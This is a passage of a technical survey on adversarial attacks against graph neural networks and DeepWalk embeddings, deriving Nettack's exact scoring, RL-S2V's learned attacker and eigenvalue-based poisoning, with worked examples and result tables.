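$$\big[\hat A^2\big]_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}}\sum_k \frac{\tilde a_{uk}\,\tilde a_{kv}}{\tilde d_k}$$

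Here $\tilde a$ is 1 for a link or a self-loop and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde d$ is the degree including the self-loop. Flipping the link between $m$ and $n$ changes only those two nodes' degrees, so only the terms for $k=m$ and $k=n$ in the sum can change, however large the graph is.

Take the entry for nodes 4 and 5. In the clean graph the sum has two terms, 1/3 for the path through node 4's self-loop and 1/2 for the path through node 5's. Dividing their total by √6 gives 0.34. Adding the link 2–4 raises node 4's degree from 3 to 4, so the first term becomes 1/4 and the divisor becomes √8. The entry falls to 0.27, and nothing else needs recomputing. Zügner and colleagues prove a general update rule of this kind, which takes constant time per entry. The running time of the whole attack is then proportional to

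$$\Delta\cdot|\mathcal A|\cdot(N\cdot h + D)$$

where $\Delta$ is the budget, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of nodes the attacker controls, $N$ the number of nodes in the graph, $h$ the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood and $D$ the number of features.

Feature changes are simpler still because the surrogate's scores are linear in $X$. Once the competing class is fixed, the gradient gives the exact effect of adding or removing a word. In tests on the surrogate for Cora-ML, changing links had a stronger effect than changing words. Using both kinds of change, Nettack needed about three to make the surrogate misclassify a target.

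### Attacking a node without touching it

In the example, adding the link 1–5 was enough to change node 4's prediction. This is an influencer attack because the link does not connect directly to node 4. Node 1 was already two steps from node 4, through node 3. The new link creates a second two-step path, through node 5, so node 1's words gain weight in node 4's score and node 5's words lose some.

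An influencer attack has no counterpart in a test-time attack on an image classifier, which handles each image separately. A bad training image can indirectly affect how the classifier labels other images by changing its weights. In a graph, one node can affect how another is classified even when the weights are fixed.

In the experiments of Zügner and colleagues, the influencer attack controls five nodes picked at random from the target's neighbourhood. It needs more changes than a direct attack because its effect reaches the target only through other nodes, whose features and links dilute it. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) still uses this idea, changing the features of influencer nodes to alter the prediction for another node. One of its baselines is a version of Nettack that changes only features.

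### Why a gradient can mislead on edges

Nettack needs its exact calculation because the gradient can rank the flips incorrectly. An attacker using the gradient would treat each entry of the adjacency matrix as a continuous number, compute all the derivatives at once and flip the link with the most promising one. A one-layer example shows how this can go wrong.

Take a target with no links, whose own words give its correct class a score of 0.55. The attacker wants to lower that score. A candidate neighbour has a score of 1 and a degree of 4, with self-loops counted in all the degrees. If the new link had a weight $a$ between 0 and 1, the target's degree would be $1+a$ and the neighbour's $4+a$, so the target's score would be

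$$s(a) = \frac{0.55}{1+a} + \frac{a}{\sqrt{(1+a)(4+a)}}$$

The derivative at $a=0$ is

$$s'(0) = -0.55 + \frac{1}{\sqrt4} = -0.05$$

According to the gradient, adding the link lowers the score. But the attacker has to go all the way to $a=1$, where the change is

$$s(1)-s(0) = \frac{0.55}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} - 0.55 = +0.04$$

The link makes the correct class stronger. The score falls at first, to about 0.547 near $a=0.13$, but it is back at 0.55 by $a=0.3$ and keeps rising. A prediction from the derivative assumes that the target's own contribution keeps falling at its initial rate over the whole step. That gives a loss of 0.55, but the step only halves the contribution, which reduces it by 0.275. The prediction also overestimates the neighbour's contribution (0.50 instead of 0.32), but by less, so the errors don't cancel.

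An attack on an image avoids this problem by taking a smaller step, but an unweighted link can only be added or removed. Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the actual change in loss for entries of the adjacency matrix, and in some of their plots the two had opposite signs. Later papers on graph attacks report the same problem. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) plots the gradient for four candidate links at every weight between 0 and 1. The value that earlier attacks used was too high for three of the links and too low for the fourth. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that following the gradient cannot guarantee an increase in the attacker's objective, because flipping a link is a step of fixed size.

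Nettack's calculation corrects this error for each single flip, at least on the surrogate. It doesn't solve a further problem that *EvA* describes, where two flips can each raise the loss on their own but lower it together. Nettack recomputes the scores after every flip, so it accounts for the flips already made, but it may still miss a pair that is useful only in combination. The earlier saliency-map attack on digits searched over pairs of pixels for the same reason.

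### What happened after retraining

For each network, Zügner and colleagues used five random splits, with labels for 20% of the nodes. They trained the surrogate on half of those labels and used the other half to decide when to stop training. From the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, they took 40 targets per split: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and 20 at random. The number of changes allowed was the target's degree plus two. They altered the graph separately for each target and trained the victim model ten times on each altered graph.

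Two simpler direct attacks served as comparisons. The random attack added links from the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. The other, called FGSM after the attack on images, used the gradient of a trained model with respect to the adjacency matrix to choose flips. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly.

| Network | Clean | Nettack | FGSM | Random | Nettack, influencers only |
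|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Citeseer | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| PolBlogs | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The clean figures are below 1 because the victim is a different model from the surrogate, trained from scratch. The surrogate had classified every target correctly, but a quarter of them by only a small margin.

Nettack made the GCN misclassify almost every target node. Its simplified model, which removed the ReLU and kept the weights fixed, was therefore good enough for finding damaging changes, even though the real GCN was retrained on the altered graph. The same changes also harmed two other kinds of model, Column Networks and DeepWalk.

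The comparison with FGSM is less clear-cut. On Cora-ML the gap between 0.01 and 0.03 is less than one target in forty, so the flaw in the gradient weakened the attack very little there. It weakened the attack much more on PolBlogs, where FGSM did worse than random links. Zügner and colleagues plausibly attribute FGSM's weaker results to the mismatch between gradients and discrete changes, but they did not test a version of Nettack that differed only in using the gradient instead of the exact calculation. On the citation networks, Nettack also had the advantage of being able to change words.

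The random attack is stronger than its name suggests, because it uses class labels and its budget lets it add more links to nodes in other classes than the target originally had in total. Random links did less damage on Cora-ML than on PolBlogs, possibly because on Cora-ML they are spread over several wrong classes. The blogs in PolBlogs fall into two political camps, so all the added links push the prediction toward the same wrong class.

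The influencer attack was much weaker than direct Nettack, and on all three networks it did less damage than adding random links to the target. On PolBlogs it lowered the share of correct predictions by only seven points. The Cora-ML figure is 0.64 instead of 0.67 in Zügner and colleagues' 2019 summary of the work, which makes little difference.

### Budgets, degrees and partial knowledge

A budget of degree plus two is generous, because it lets the attacker delete every link the target has and add two false ones. That is about eight changes for a Cora-ML paper with the average number of links, and about 29 for an average political blog.

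This matters for how Zügner and colleagues' results by degree should be read:

| Target's degree | Correct, clean graph | Correct after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.878 | 0.003 |
| 6–10 | 0.823 | 0.009 |
| 11–20 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| 21–100 | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| above 100 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Having many links seems to give almost no protection, but the attacker could make more than 100 changes for the nodes in the last row. Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark allows only one to five changes, regardless of degree. But under the seven attacks they tested, undefended models misclassified high-degree targets only 5% to 28% of the time, depending on the attack and the model. They also argue that the usual set of 40 targets, copied from Nettack, makes attacks look stronger than they are because it includes too few high-degree nodes. Ten of their own 50 targets are the nodes with the most links.

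On homophilous graphs, Nettack had the best average rank of the seven attacks in the benchmark, across three networks, four undefended models and five budgets. On two heterophilous networks, where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, it came second to last. With one flip on the Squirrel network, it made a retrained GCN misclassify 2.8% of the targets, while a gradient attack called FGA reached 63.9%. Exact scores therefore don't outperform gradients on every kind of graph. Nettack and three of the other attacks also failed to finish within the 120-hour limit on a citation network of 169,343 papers.

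A real attacker may not see the whole graph, so Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack with only the part of Cora-ML nearest the target. This part included the target's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on up to a chosen size. Nettack trained its surrogate on that part alone, and the victim trained on the full graph with the flips inserted. A direct attack still did serious damage with 10% of the graph, about 280 papers. An influencer attack, which best fits the fraudster with a few hijacked accounts, needed 75% of the graph and more changes.

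### Learning to choose the ends of a link

Dai and colleagues allowed for an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals. Their main method, RL-S2V, needs only the labels that the fixed classifier predicts when queried. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

The attack is a sequence of $m$ moves. The state $s$ is the current graph together with the target, and a move adds or deletes one link. The reward comes only after the last move, and is +1 if the classifier gets the target wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The program learns a function $Q$ that estimates, for each possible move, the final reward if the program plays as well as it can afterwards.

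A graph with 2,708 nodes has nearly 3.7 million pairs, too many to score at every move. RL-S2V therefore chooses one end of the link first and the other end second, using two functions:

$$Q_1(s,u) = \max_v Q_2(s,u,v), \qquad Q_2(s,u,v) = \begin{cases} r & \text{after the last move}\\[2pt] \max_{u'} Q_1(s',u') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the state after flipping the link between $u$ and $v$. The value of the first end $u$ is the value of the best link that starts at $u$. Each move now requires computing about 5,400 scores instead of 3.7 million. Both functions are graph neural networks, which represent a node by its surroundings rather than its identity. This lets the attacker apply what it has learned to nodes and graphs it has not queried.

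The paper also introduced two methods for attackers with more access. GradArgmax, a white-box attack, computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix. It changes the link whose derivative is largest in magnitude and has the right sign (positive to add a missing link, negative to delete an existing one), then repeats. The genetic algorithm requires the classifier's confidence in its predictions. It keeps 100 altered graphs and, in each of ten rounds, combines the most damaging ones and makes random changes to the results.

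Dai and colleagues tested these attacks on node classification, allowing each to delete only one link, within two links of the target. They included an exhaustive search, which tries every permitted deletion and so gives the best result any attack could achieve. The table shows a GCN's accuracy. The Finance dataset is a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, and the task is to recognise abnormal transactions.

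| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| random deletion | 67.6% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| GradArgmax | 63.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| genetic algorithm | 63.7% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| RL-S2V | 62.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
| exhaustive search | 62.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

Deleting one link lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by about ten percentage points. GradArgmax achieved nearly all of that drop, so the gradient was a good guide here. The choice was also easy, because there were few links near each target and the attack considered only deletions. On these sparse networks, an attacker who can query the model could try every deletion and do slightly better than RL-S2V.

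RL-S2V, the learned attacker, is more useful when it can't query the model about its target. After training on one set of Cora papers, it chose which links to delete for 500 others without any queries. Its deletions lowered the GCN's accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, while random deletions lowered it to 78.4% and exhaustive search to 70.8%. The attacker had learned something general about which links the GCN relies on, though it caused only about half the drop that exhaustive search did.

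The experiments differ too much to compare these drops with Nettack's larger ones. Nettack was allowed several changes per target, could add links and alter words, and was tested on 40 selected nodes with the model retrained. Dai and colleagues deleted one link, kept the model fixed and measured accuracy on 1,000 test nodes in each citation network, including nodes that the GCN already got wrong. They estimated that two changes would lower accuracy to 60% or less, but considered two too many for nodes with so few links.

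GradArgmax, the attack that uses gradients, did much worse when the task was to classify whole graphs. Dai and colleagues generated 15,000 random graphs and trained a network called structure2vec to say whether each had one, two or three connected components. The correct answer is easy to compute, so they could reject any change that altered it. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the version with five rounds of message passing between neighbours was 97.9% accurate. Random changes lowered its accuracy to 85.7%, GradArgmax to 75.5%, RL-S2V to 49.5% and the genetic algorithm to 42.5%. With two rounds, GradArgmax was no better than random changes. Dai and colleagues suggest that GradArgmax did poorly because the classifier's final step pools the vectors of all the nodes into one. Backpropagating through that step spreads the gradient over every node, so most candidate links have similar derivatives.

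In one connected graph, RL-S2V added a link between two nodes that were only two steps apart, and the classifier then wrongly predicted two components. The attacker's policy also worked on new graphs, where it reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 44.7% without querying the classifier. Dai and colleagues concluded that the classifier's mistakes follow a consistent pattern. To defend the node classifiers with little extra computation, they deleted random links during training, which raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point.

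Later attacks still used reinforcement learning but changed how the attacker could alter the graph. According to the survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), Sun and colleagues (2020) argued that adding new nodes, such as forged accounts, is more realistic than editing the links between existing ones. Ma and colleagues (2021) reported that their method, ReWatt, outperformed RL-S2V, and attributed this partly to a better balance between added and deleted links.

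## Poisoning DeepWalk through the eigenvalues of the graph, 2018–2019

Nettack and RL-S2V look for flips that make a classifier mislabel a node. DeepWalk learns its vectors without labels, and its users may later apply them to several tasks. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore looked for flips that make the vectors themselves worse. They posted their attack in September 2018 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019.

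Bojchevski and Günnemann estimated the loss after each flip without drawing new random walks or training DeepWalk again. They used a formula for the loss that depends only on the eigenvalues of the graph, and estimated how far each flip would move those eigenvalues. Measuring the loss directly on Cora-ML would take one training run for each of 3.9 million pairs of nodes. A gradient can't replace those runs, because drawing random walks is not differentiable.

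### The matrix behind the random walks

The formula starts from a result in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization* (Qiu, Dong and colleagues, 2017). The result applies to a version of DeepWalk that trains with negative sampling instead of the binary tree that Perozzi and colleagues used. For every pair of nodes close together on a walk, negative sampling draws $b$ random pairs. Training raises the dot product of the vectors for the real pair and lowers it for the random ones.

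With a window of one step, the part of the training objective that concerns nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$A_{ij}\log g(z) + b\,\frac{d_i d_j}{\mathrm{vol}(A)}\,\log g(-z), \qquad g(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $z$ is the dot product, $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ is the sum of all degrees. The first term rewards a high dot product for linked nodes. The second penalises it in proportion to how often the two nodes would meet by chance. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

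$$z = \log\frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)\,A_{ij}}{b\,d_i d_j}$$

In the five-node graph with links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, the degrees add up to 10. Nodes 4 and 5 have degrees 2 and 1, so with $b=1$ the fraction is 10/(2 × 1) = 5. They occur next to each other on random walks five times as often as they would by chance, and the best dot product is log 5 = 1.61. For nodes 3 and 4, the fraction is 10/(3 × 2) = 1.67 and the best dot product is 0.51. These values are lower because walks from node 3 can also go to nodes 1 and 2.

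For a longer window of $T$ steps, Qiu and colleagues average over walks of each length. With $D$ the diagonal matrix of degrees, $P = D^{-1}A$ holds the probabilities of moving from one node to another in one step, and $P^r$ holds the probabilities for $r$ steps. DeepWalk then factorises the logarithm, entry by entry, of

$$M = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\,S, \qquad S = \Big(\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^r\Big)D^{-1}$$

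Factorising a matrix here means finding vectors whose dot products reproduce its entries. Two nodes that never appear together within the window have an entry of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by replacing every entry below 1 with 1 before taking the logarithm, which gives $\hat M = \log(\max(M,1))$.

The equivalence holds for infinitely long walks on an undirected, connected graph that is not bipartite (a bipartite graph's nodes split into two groups, with links only between the groups). It also assumes vectors long enough to give every pair of nodes its own best dot product. In practice, the vectors are deliberately much shorter. Bojchevski and Günnemann used $K = 64$ numbers per node on networks of up to 2,810 nodes, so the vectors can only approximate $\hat M$.

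### How training drops out

The standard tool for such approximations is the singular value decomposition. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple layers, each with a weight, its singular value, and sorts them from largest to smallest. The best approximation with $K$ dimensions keeps the first $K$ layers. The error it leaves is the root of the summed squares of the singular values it discards:

$$\mathcal L_1(A) = \Big[\sum_{p=K+1}^{N}\sigma_p^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

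The error depends only on the singular values, so it can be calculated without computing the singular vectors. For example, if a matrix has singular values 5, 3, 2 and 1, and $K=2$, the error is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2} \approx 2.24$.

The inner half of the bi-level problem, training the embedding, therefore has a known solution. For any graph, $\mathcal L_1$ gives the loss of the best possible embedding, so the attacker only has to find the flips that make $\mathcal L_1$ large. In effect, these flips spread the graph's structure over more dimensions than the embedding has.

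This objective measures how well the vectors fit the poisoned graph, but the victim cares about how well they describe the real one. An attacker who adds a coherent false community might do great harm without raising the loss, since the embedding would fit the false community well. A higher loss also does not always mean more harm. When Bojchevski and Günnemann removed the links whose ends had the most neighbours, the loss rose more than under any other simple rule they tried, but classification from the vectors did not worsen the most.

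Even with training gone, each flip would still require a new decomposition of a matrix with 7.9 million entries. Their first shortcut was a gradient. They keep the eigenvectors $u_p$ of the clean $\hat M$ fixed and let only the eigenvalues change:

$$\mathcal L_2(A') = \Big[\sum_{p=K+1}^{N}\big(u_p^{\top}(\hat M+\Delta\hat M)\,u_p\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

The error of this approximation is at most $\|\Delta\hat M\|_F$, the square root of the sum of squared changes to the entries of $\hat M$. The expression has a derivative with respect to every entry of $A$, so one calculation scores all flips. But this calculation needs the full matrix in memory, and because the derivative describes an infinitesimal change to a link, it can poorly estimate the effect of a whole flip, as it did for GCNs.

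### Writing the walks in terms of eigenvalues

The method that Bojchevski and Günnemann preferred starts from the equation

$$Au = \lambda D u$$

A vector $u$ and number $\lambda$ that satisfy it are a generalised eigenvector and eigenvalue of the graph. Dividing by the degrees gives $Pu=\lambda u$, so one step of a random walk multiplies $u$ by $\lambda$, and $r$ steps multiply it by $\lambda^r$. Put all the eigenvectors in the columns of a matrix $U$, scaled so that $u^{\top}Du=1$, and all the eigenvalues in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$. Then $P^r = U\Lambda^rU^{\top}D$, and multiplying by $D^{-1}$ and adding up the steps gives

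$$S = U\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{T}\Lambda^r\Big)U^{\top}$$

The eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and summing their powers gives the most weight to the large positive ones. For $T=5$, an eigenvalue of 0.9 contributes 3.69, while −0.9 contributes only −0.75 because its odd and even powers partly cancel. Large positive eigenvalues correspond to patterns that change slowly along the links, such as membership in one of two loosely connected communities.

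Qiu and colleagues had instead used the eigenvalues of the normalised matrix $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$. These equal the generalised eigenvalues, but the effect of a flip is harder to study in the normalised matrix. Adding the link 2–4 to the five-node graph changes the degrees of nodes 2 and 4, which changes the normalised weights of all five links at those nodes. In the generalised equation, the same flip changes only two entries of $A$ and two of $D$, each by 1.

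### What one flip does to an eigenvalue

Suppose that a flip changes $A$ by $\Delta A$ and $D$ by $\Delta D$, and that the eigenvalue and eigenvector change by $\Delta\lambda$ and $\Delta u$. If these changes are small, their products with one another are smaller still. Dropping the products leaves

$$A\,\Delta u + \Delta A\,u = \lambda D\,\Delta u + \lambda\,\Delta D\,u + \Delta\lambda\,D u$$

Multiply from the left by $u^{\top}$. Since $u^{\top}A = \lambda u^{\top}D$, the two terms with $\Delta u$ cancel, and $u^{\top}Du$ equals 1. The result is

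$$\Delta\lambda \approx u^{\top}(\Delta A - \lambda\,\Delta D)\,u$$

Let $\Delta w$ be $+1$ if the flip adds a link between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $-1$ if it removes one. Only two entries of $\Delta A$ and two of $\Delta D$ differ from zero, so the formula becomes

$$\Delta\lambda \approx \Delta w\,\big(2u_iu_j - \lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)\big)$$

Once the attacker has the eigenvectors of the clean graph, each new eigenvalue takes a handful of multiplications.

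In one case the exact answer is easy to work out and compare. Take two unlinked nodes that have the same $d$ neighbours. The vector with $1/\sqrt{2d}$ at one of them, $-1/\sqrt{2d}$ at the other and zeros everywhere else is an eigenvector with $\lambda=0$, because the two values cancel at every shared neighbour. If the attacker links the pair, the formula predicts

$$\Delta\lambda \approx 2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}\cdot\Big(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}\Big) = -\frac1d$$

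The pattern is still an eigenvector after the flip. Each of the two nodes now has degree $d+1$ and one neighbour with the opposite value, so the true eigenvalue is $-1/(d+1)$. If the link is then removed, the formula predicts that the eigenvalue rises by $d/(d+1)^2$, but it actually rises by $1/(d+1)$.

| Shared neighbours $d$ | Adding the link: predicted | Adding: exact | Removing it: predicted | Removing: exact |
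|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.000 | −0.500 | +0.250 | +0.500 |
| 3 | −0.333 | −0.250 | +0.188 | +0.250 |
| 9 | −0.111 | −0.100 | +0.090 | +0.100 |

The formula is accurate for well-connected nodes but inaccurate for nodes with one or two links. Adding one link is a small change to a node with nine neighbours but doubles the degree of a node with one. The formula consistently overestimates the effect of the addition here and underestimates that of the removal. Nodes 1 and 2 of the five-node graph are a pair of this kind with $d=1$. Nodes with so few links are probably common in Citeseer, where the average paper has fewer than four.

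Summing the powers makes the error worse. With $T=5$ and $d=1$, the predicted eigenvalue of −1 gives a sum of −1, while the true value of −0.5 gives −0.34. The loss squares these sums, so the predicted contribution to the loss is more than eight times the true one. With $d=9$, it is about 21% too large.

### From eigenvalues to a score for each flip

The generalised eigenvalues do not give the singular values of $S$ exactly, because the columns of $U$ are scaled by the degrees. Bojchevski and Günnemann use an upper bound from Qiu and colleagues instead. With $\tilde\lambda_p$ the predicted eigenvalues after the flip and $d_{\min}$ the smallest degree in the altered graph,

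$$\tilde\sigma_p = \frac{1}{d_{\min}}\,\Big|\sum_{r=1}^{T}\tilde\lambda_p^{\,r}\Big|$$

Sorted from largest to smallest, these values take the place of the true singular values in the loss:

$$\mathcal L_3(A') = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)+2\Delta w}{T\,b}\,\Big[\sum_{p=K+1}^{N}\tilde\sigma_p^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute the generalised eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the clean graph once.
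2. List the candidate flips. For deletions these are all the existing links, except one that the attack keeps at random for each node so that no node ends up isolated. For additions they are 20,000 randomly chosen pairs of unlinked nodes.
3. Predict the new eigenvalues for each candidate and compute $\mathcal L_3$.
4. Make the $f$ flips with the highest values.

The running time grows in proportion to $|V||E| + C|V|\log|V|$, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes, $|E|$ the number of links and $C$ the number of candidates. The logarithm comes from sorting. Computing the changes in the eigenvalues took a few seconds on the test networks.

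The attack uses no labels or features. Its implementation in the software library DeepRobust, documented on the manual page *Node Embedding Attack and Defense*, takes only the adjacency matrix as data. The attacker must also choose $T$, $b$ and $K$, and in the main experiments the attacker knew the values the victim would use.

Bojchevski and Günnemann also got better results by adding links indirectly. They first added several times as many random links as the budget allows, then used the score to choose which $f$ to keep and removed the rest. This may work better because the eigenvectors come from a graph that already contains the false links, so the formula only has to predict the effect of removing them.

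The same method covers spectral embedding, which takes its vectors from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian $L = D-A$ with the $K$ smallest eigenvalues. The loss is the sum of those eigenvalues. For the normalised Laplacian, each one is 1 minus a generalised eigenvalue of $A$, and a flip changes it by about

$$\Delta w\,\big((u_i-u_j)^2 - \lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)\big)$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the attacker gains most by linking two nodes whose values in the eigenvector are far apart. Without normalisation, the second term disappears, leaving $\Delta w\,(u_i-u_j)^2$. The paper prints this last formula with a minus sign, but its proof gives a plus sign, and adding a link can never lower an eigenvalue of $L$.

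### How far to trust the score

Among other differences from the true loss, $\mathcal L_3$ leaves out the logarithm, because neither group knew of a way to calculate how the entry-by-entry logarithm changes a matrix's spectrum. The omission is significant because in $\hat M$, every entry of $M$ below 1 becomes zero and large entries shrink sharply. An entry of 100 becomes 4.6 and one of 10 becomes 2.3, so a tenfold difference becomes twofold.

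 An entry of 100 becomes 4.6 and one of 10 becomes 2.3, so a tenfold difference turns into a twofold one.

The bound on the singular values adds another distortion because it divides by the smallest degree in the whole graph. For the pair with nine shared neighbours, linking the two nodes raises each one's degree to 10 and gives $S$ an eigenvalue of size 0.0909/10, or about 0.009. If some other node in the graph has only one link, the bound for the pair is 0.091, ten times too large. Bojchevski and Günnemann plotted the true singular values of $S$ against their bounds for all three networks and described the gap as relatively small overall, though it varied between networks.

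They tested the combined effect of these approximations on 20,000 random flips in Cora-ML. With $K=32$, the correlation between $\mathcal L_3$ and the true loss, which includes the logarithm, was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. They report the same pattern for $K=64$ and $K=128$. This is strong evidence that the closed form ranks flips much better than the gradient does, and it justifies leaving out the logarithm, at least on this network. Cora-ML has only 7,981 links, so most of the flips must have been additions, and the test provides weaker evidence about deletions.

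They also compared predicted and exact eigenvalues for 5,000 random flips and found average errors several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. This is compatible with the errors of up to 100% in the table above, because most flips barely move most of the 2,810 eigenvalues, and an average over random flips reflects those easy cases. The attack selects the flips with the largest predicted effects, where a formula for small changes is least reliable. Neither the average error nor the correlation shows how accurate the score is for those flips.

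Sampling the candidates also limits the attack. The 20,000 pairs are about 0.5% of the 3.9 million links missing from Cora-ML, so most of the 250 best additions are almost certainly not among them. The 250 that the attacker picks are the top 1.25% of a random sample, and roughly 49,000 of the possible additions are of that quality.

The attack also scores each flip on the clean graph, as if no other flips were made, whereas Nettack recomputes its scores after each change. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried periodically recomputing the exact eigenvalues and saw no benefit, which suggests that the flips they chose interfered little with one another. There could still be sets of flips that do harm only in combination, which Nettack can miss too.

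To analyse the worst case, Bojchevski and Günnemann assumed an attacker who knows everything. Because their attack relies on approximations, the damage they measured is a lower limit on what such an attacker could do.

### Damage to the embedding as a whole

To measure the damage, Bojchevski and Günnemann retrained DeepWalk on each poisoned graph, with the logarithm in place, and used the vectors to classify nodes with logistic regression. They compared their attack with three baselines: random flips, removing the links whose two ends had the highest total degree, and removing the links with the highest eigencentrality, which is high for links next to other central links. For additions they used only the random and degree baselines, because eigencentrality was too slow to compute for all the missing links.

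On Cora-ML the attack did up to about 5% more damage than the strongest of these rules. When it removed 250 links (3.1%), the F1 score fell by 3.6% with vectors from factorising $\hat M$ and by 4.0% with vectors from skip-gram training with negative sampling. Removing the same number of links by eigencentrality lowered it by less than 1% in both cases. The skip-gram result matters more because it shows that flips chosen through the matrix formula also harm DeepWalk when it learns from actual walks. The poisoned graphs also harmed other embedding methods and GCNs.

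The effect was much larger on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 blogs with an average of 27 links each. Adding 6% more links (about 1,000 false ones) lowered classification performance by more than 23%. Removing links did less harm, probably because in a network this dense the remaining links still show which political camp a blog belongs to.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2022) tested nine embedding methods, including DeepWalk, against 14 simple ways of choosing links. On the citation networks, it too found that adding links damaged classification more than removing them when the budget was below about 20% of the links. Above that, removing links did more damage. This makes sense for very large budgets, because removing 90% of the links leaves very little to learn from, while adding 90% more keeps all the real ones.

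Mara and colleagues found no significant differences overall between the simple rules, even though some of them used the class labels. They did not test the eigenvalue attack, so the evidence that it beats simple rules comes from Bojchevski and Günnemann's own experiments, which compared it with three such rules. On Citeseer, the most damaging deletion rule in the later study removed links between high-degree and low-degree nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann had not used that rule as a baseline.

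The later study also suggests that an attacker does less damage when the graph must stay connected. Across all methods and networks, the F1 score averaged 0.651 after random deletions that never disconnected the graph, compared with 0.612 when deletions could disconnect it. Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack follows a looser rule that protects one link per node but still allows the graph to split into pieces.

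### Which links the attack chooses

If the harmful links shared an obvious feature, an attacker could find them without eigenvalues and a defender could screen for them. Bojchevski and Günnemann examined the 1,000 links in Cora-ML that their method ranked highest. These links involved nodes of low, medium and high degree, and their centrality was distributed much like that of the remaining links. Their conference poster concluded that no simple heuristic can find the adversarial links, but this evidence covers only degree and centrality on one network. It doesn't show, for example, how often the chosen links join papers from the same class.

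A real attacker can usually change only some parts of a network. To test the attack under this limit, 10%, 25% or 50% of the nodes were protected at random, and every candidate flip that touched one of them was discarded. The attack did less damage as the protected share grew, but it still did more than the simple rules, and it harmed the embedding even with half the nodes protected.

Protecting half the nodes removes about three quarters of the possible flips, since both ends of a link must be unprotected. That requirement is stricter than reality, because a spammer can follow any account from one he controls. But leaving half the nodes open to the attacker is far too generous, because few spammers control half of a social network. The restricted attacker also still sees the entire graph, which he needs to compute the eigenvectors.

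### Attacking one node

An attacker who cares about a single node has little use for the overall loss. He needs to know where a flip would move that node's vector, which requires the changes in the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. Bojchevski and Günnemann first replace DeepWalk's vectors with a simpler version,

$$\bar Z = U\sum_{r=1}^{T}\Lambda^r$$

in which each node's vector lists its entries in the eigenvectors, weighted by the sums of powers. These vectors performed about as well as the originals on later tasks. The attacker uses them only to choose flips, and the tests use standard DeepWalk vectors.

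The change in an eigenvector follows from the same equation as the change in the eigenvalue. Collecting the terms with $\Delta u$ on one side gives

$$(A-\lambda D)\,\Delta u = -(\Delta A - \Delta\lambda\,D - \lambda\,\Delta D)\,u$$

The matrix on the left has no inverse, because it sends $u$ itself to zero. The pseudo-inverse, written with a superscript plus, gives the smallest solution instead:

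$$\Delta u = -(A-\lambda D)^{+}(\Delta A - \Delta\lambda\,D - \lambda\,\Delta D)\,u$$

For a flip between $i$ and $j$, let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\Delta u = -(A-\lambda D)^{+}\Big(\Delta w\big[(u_j-\lambda u_i)\,e_i + (u_i-\lambda u_j)\,e_j\big] - \Delta\lambda\,Du\Big)$$

The paper's version of this last formula multiplies the whole bracket by $\Delta w$, which gives the $\Delta\lambda$ term the wrong sign when the attacker removes a link. The more general formula above it doesn't have this problem.

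The two unlinked nodes with the same $d$ neighbours provide a quick check. With $\lambda=0$, the part in square brackets equals $-u$. Since $\Delta\lambda=-1/d$ and $Du = d\,u$, the last term adds $u$ back, so the predicted change is zero. This is correct because linking the two nodes changes only the pattern's scale.

The pseudo-inverse takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't depend on which edge is flipped, so the attacker computes it once for each eigenvector and reuses it for every candidate flip. Calculating the eigenvector changes took a few minutes on these networks.

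To attack a node's classification, Bojchevski and Günnemann train a logistic regression on the clean vectors. They then consider every possible flip at the target $t$, estimate its new vector and compute the margin

$$m(t) = p_{\text{correct}} - \max_{c\,\neq\,\text{correct}} p_c$$

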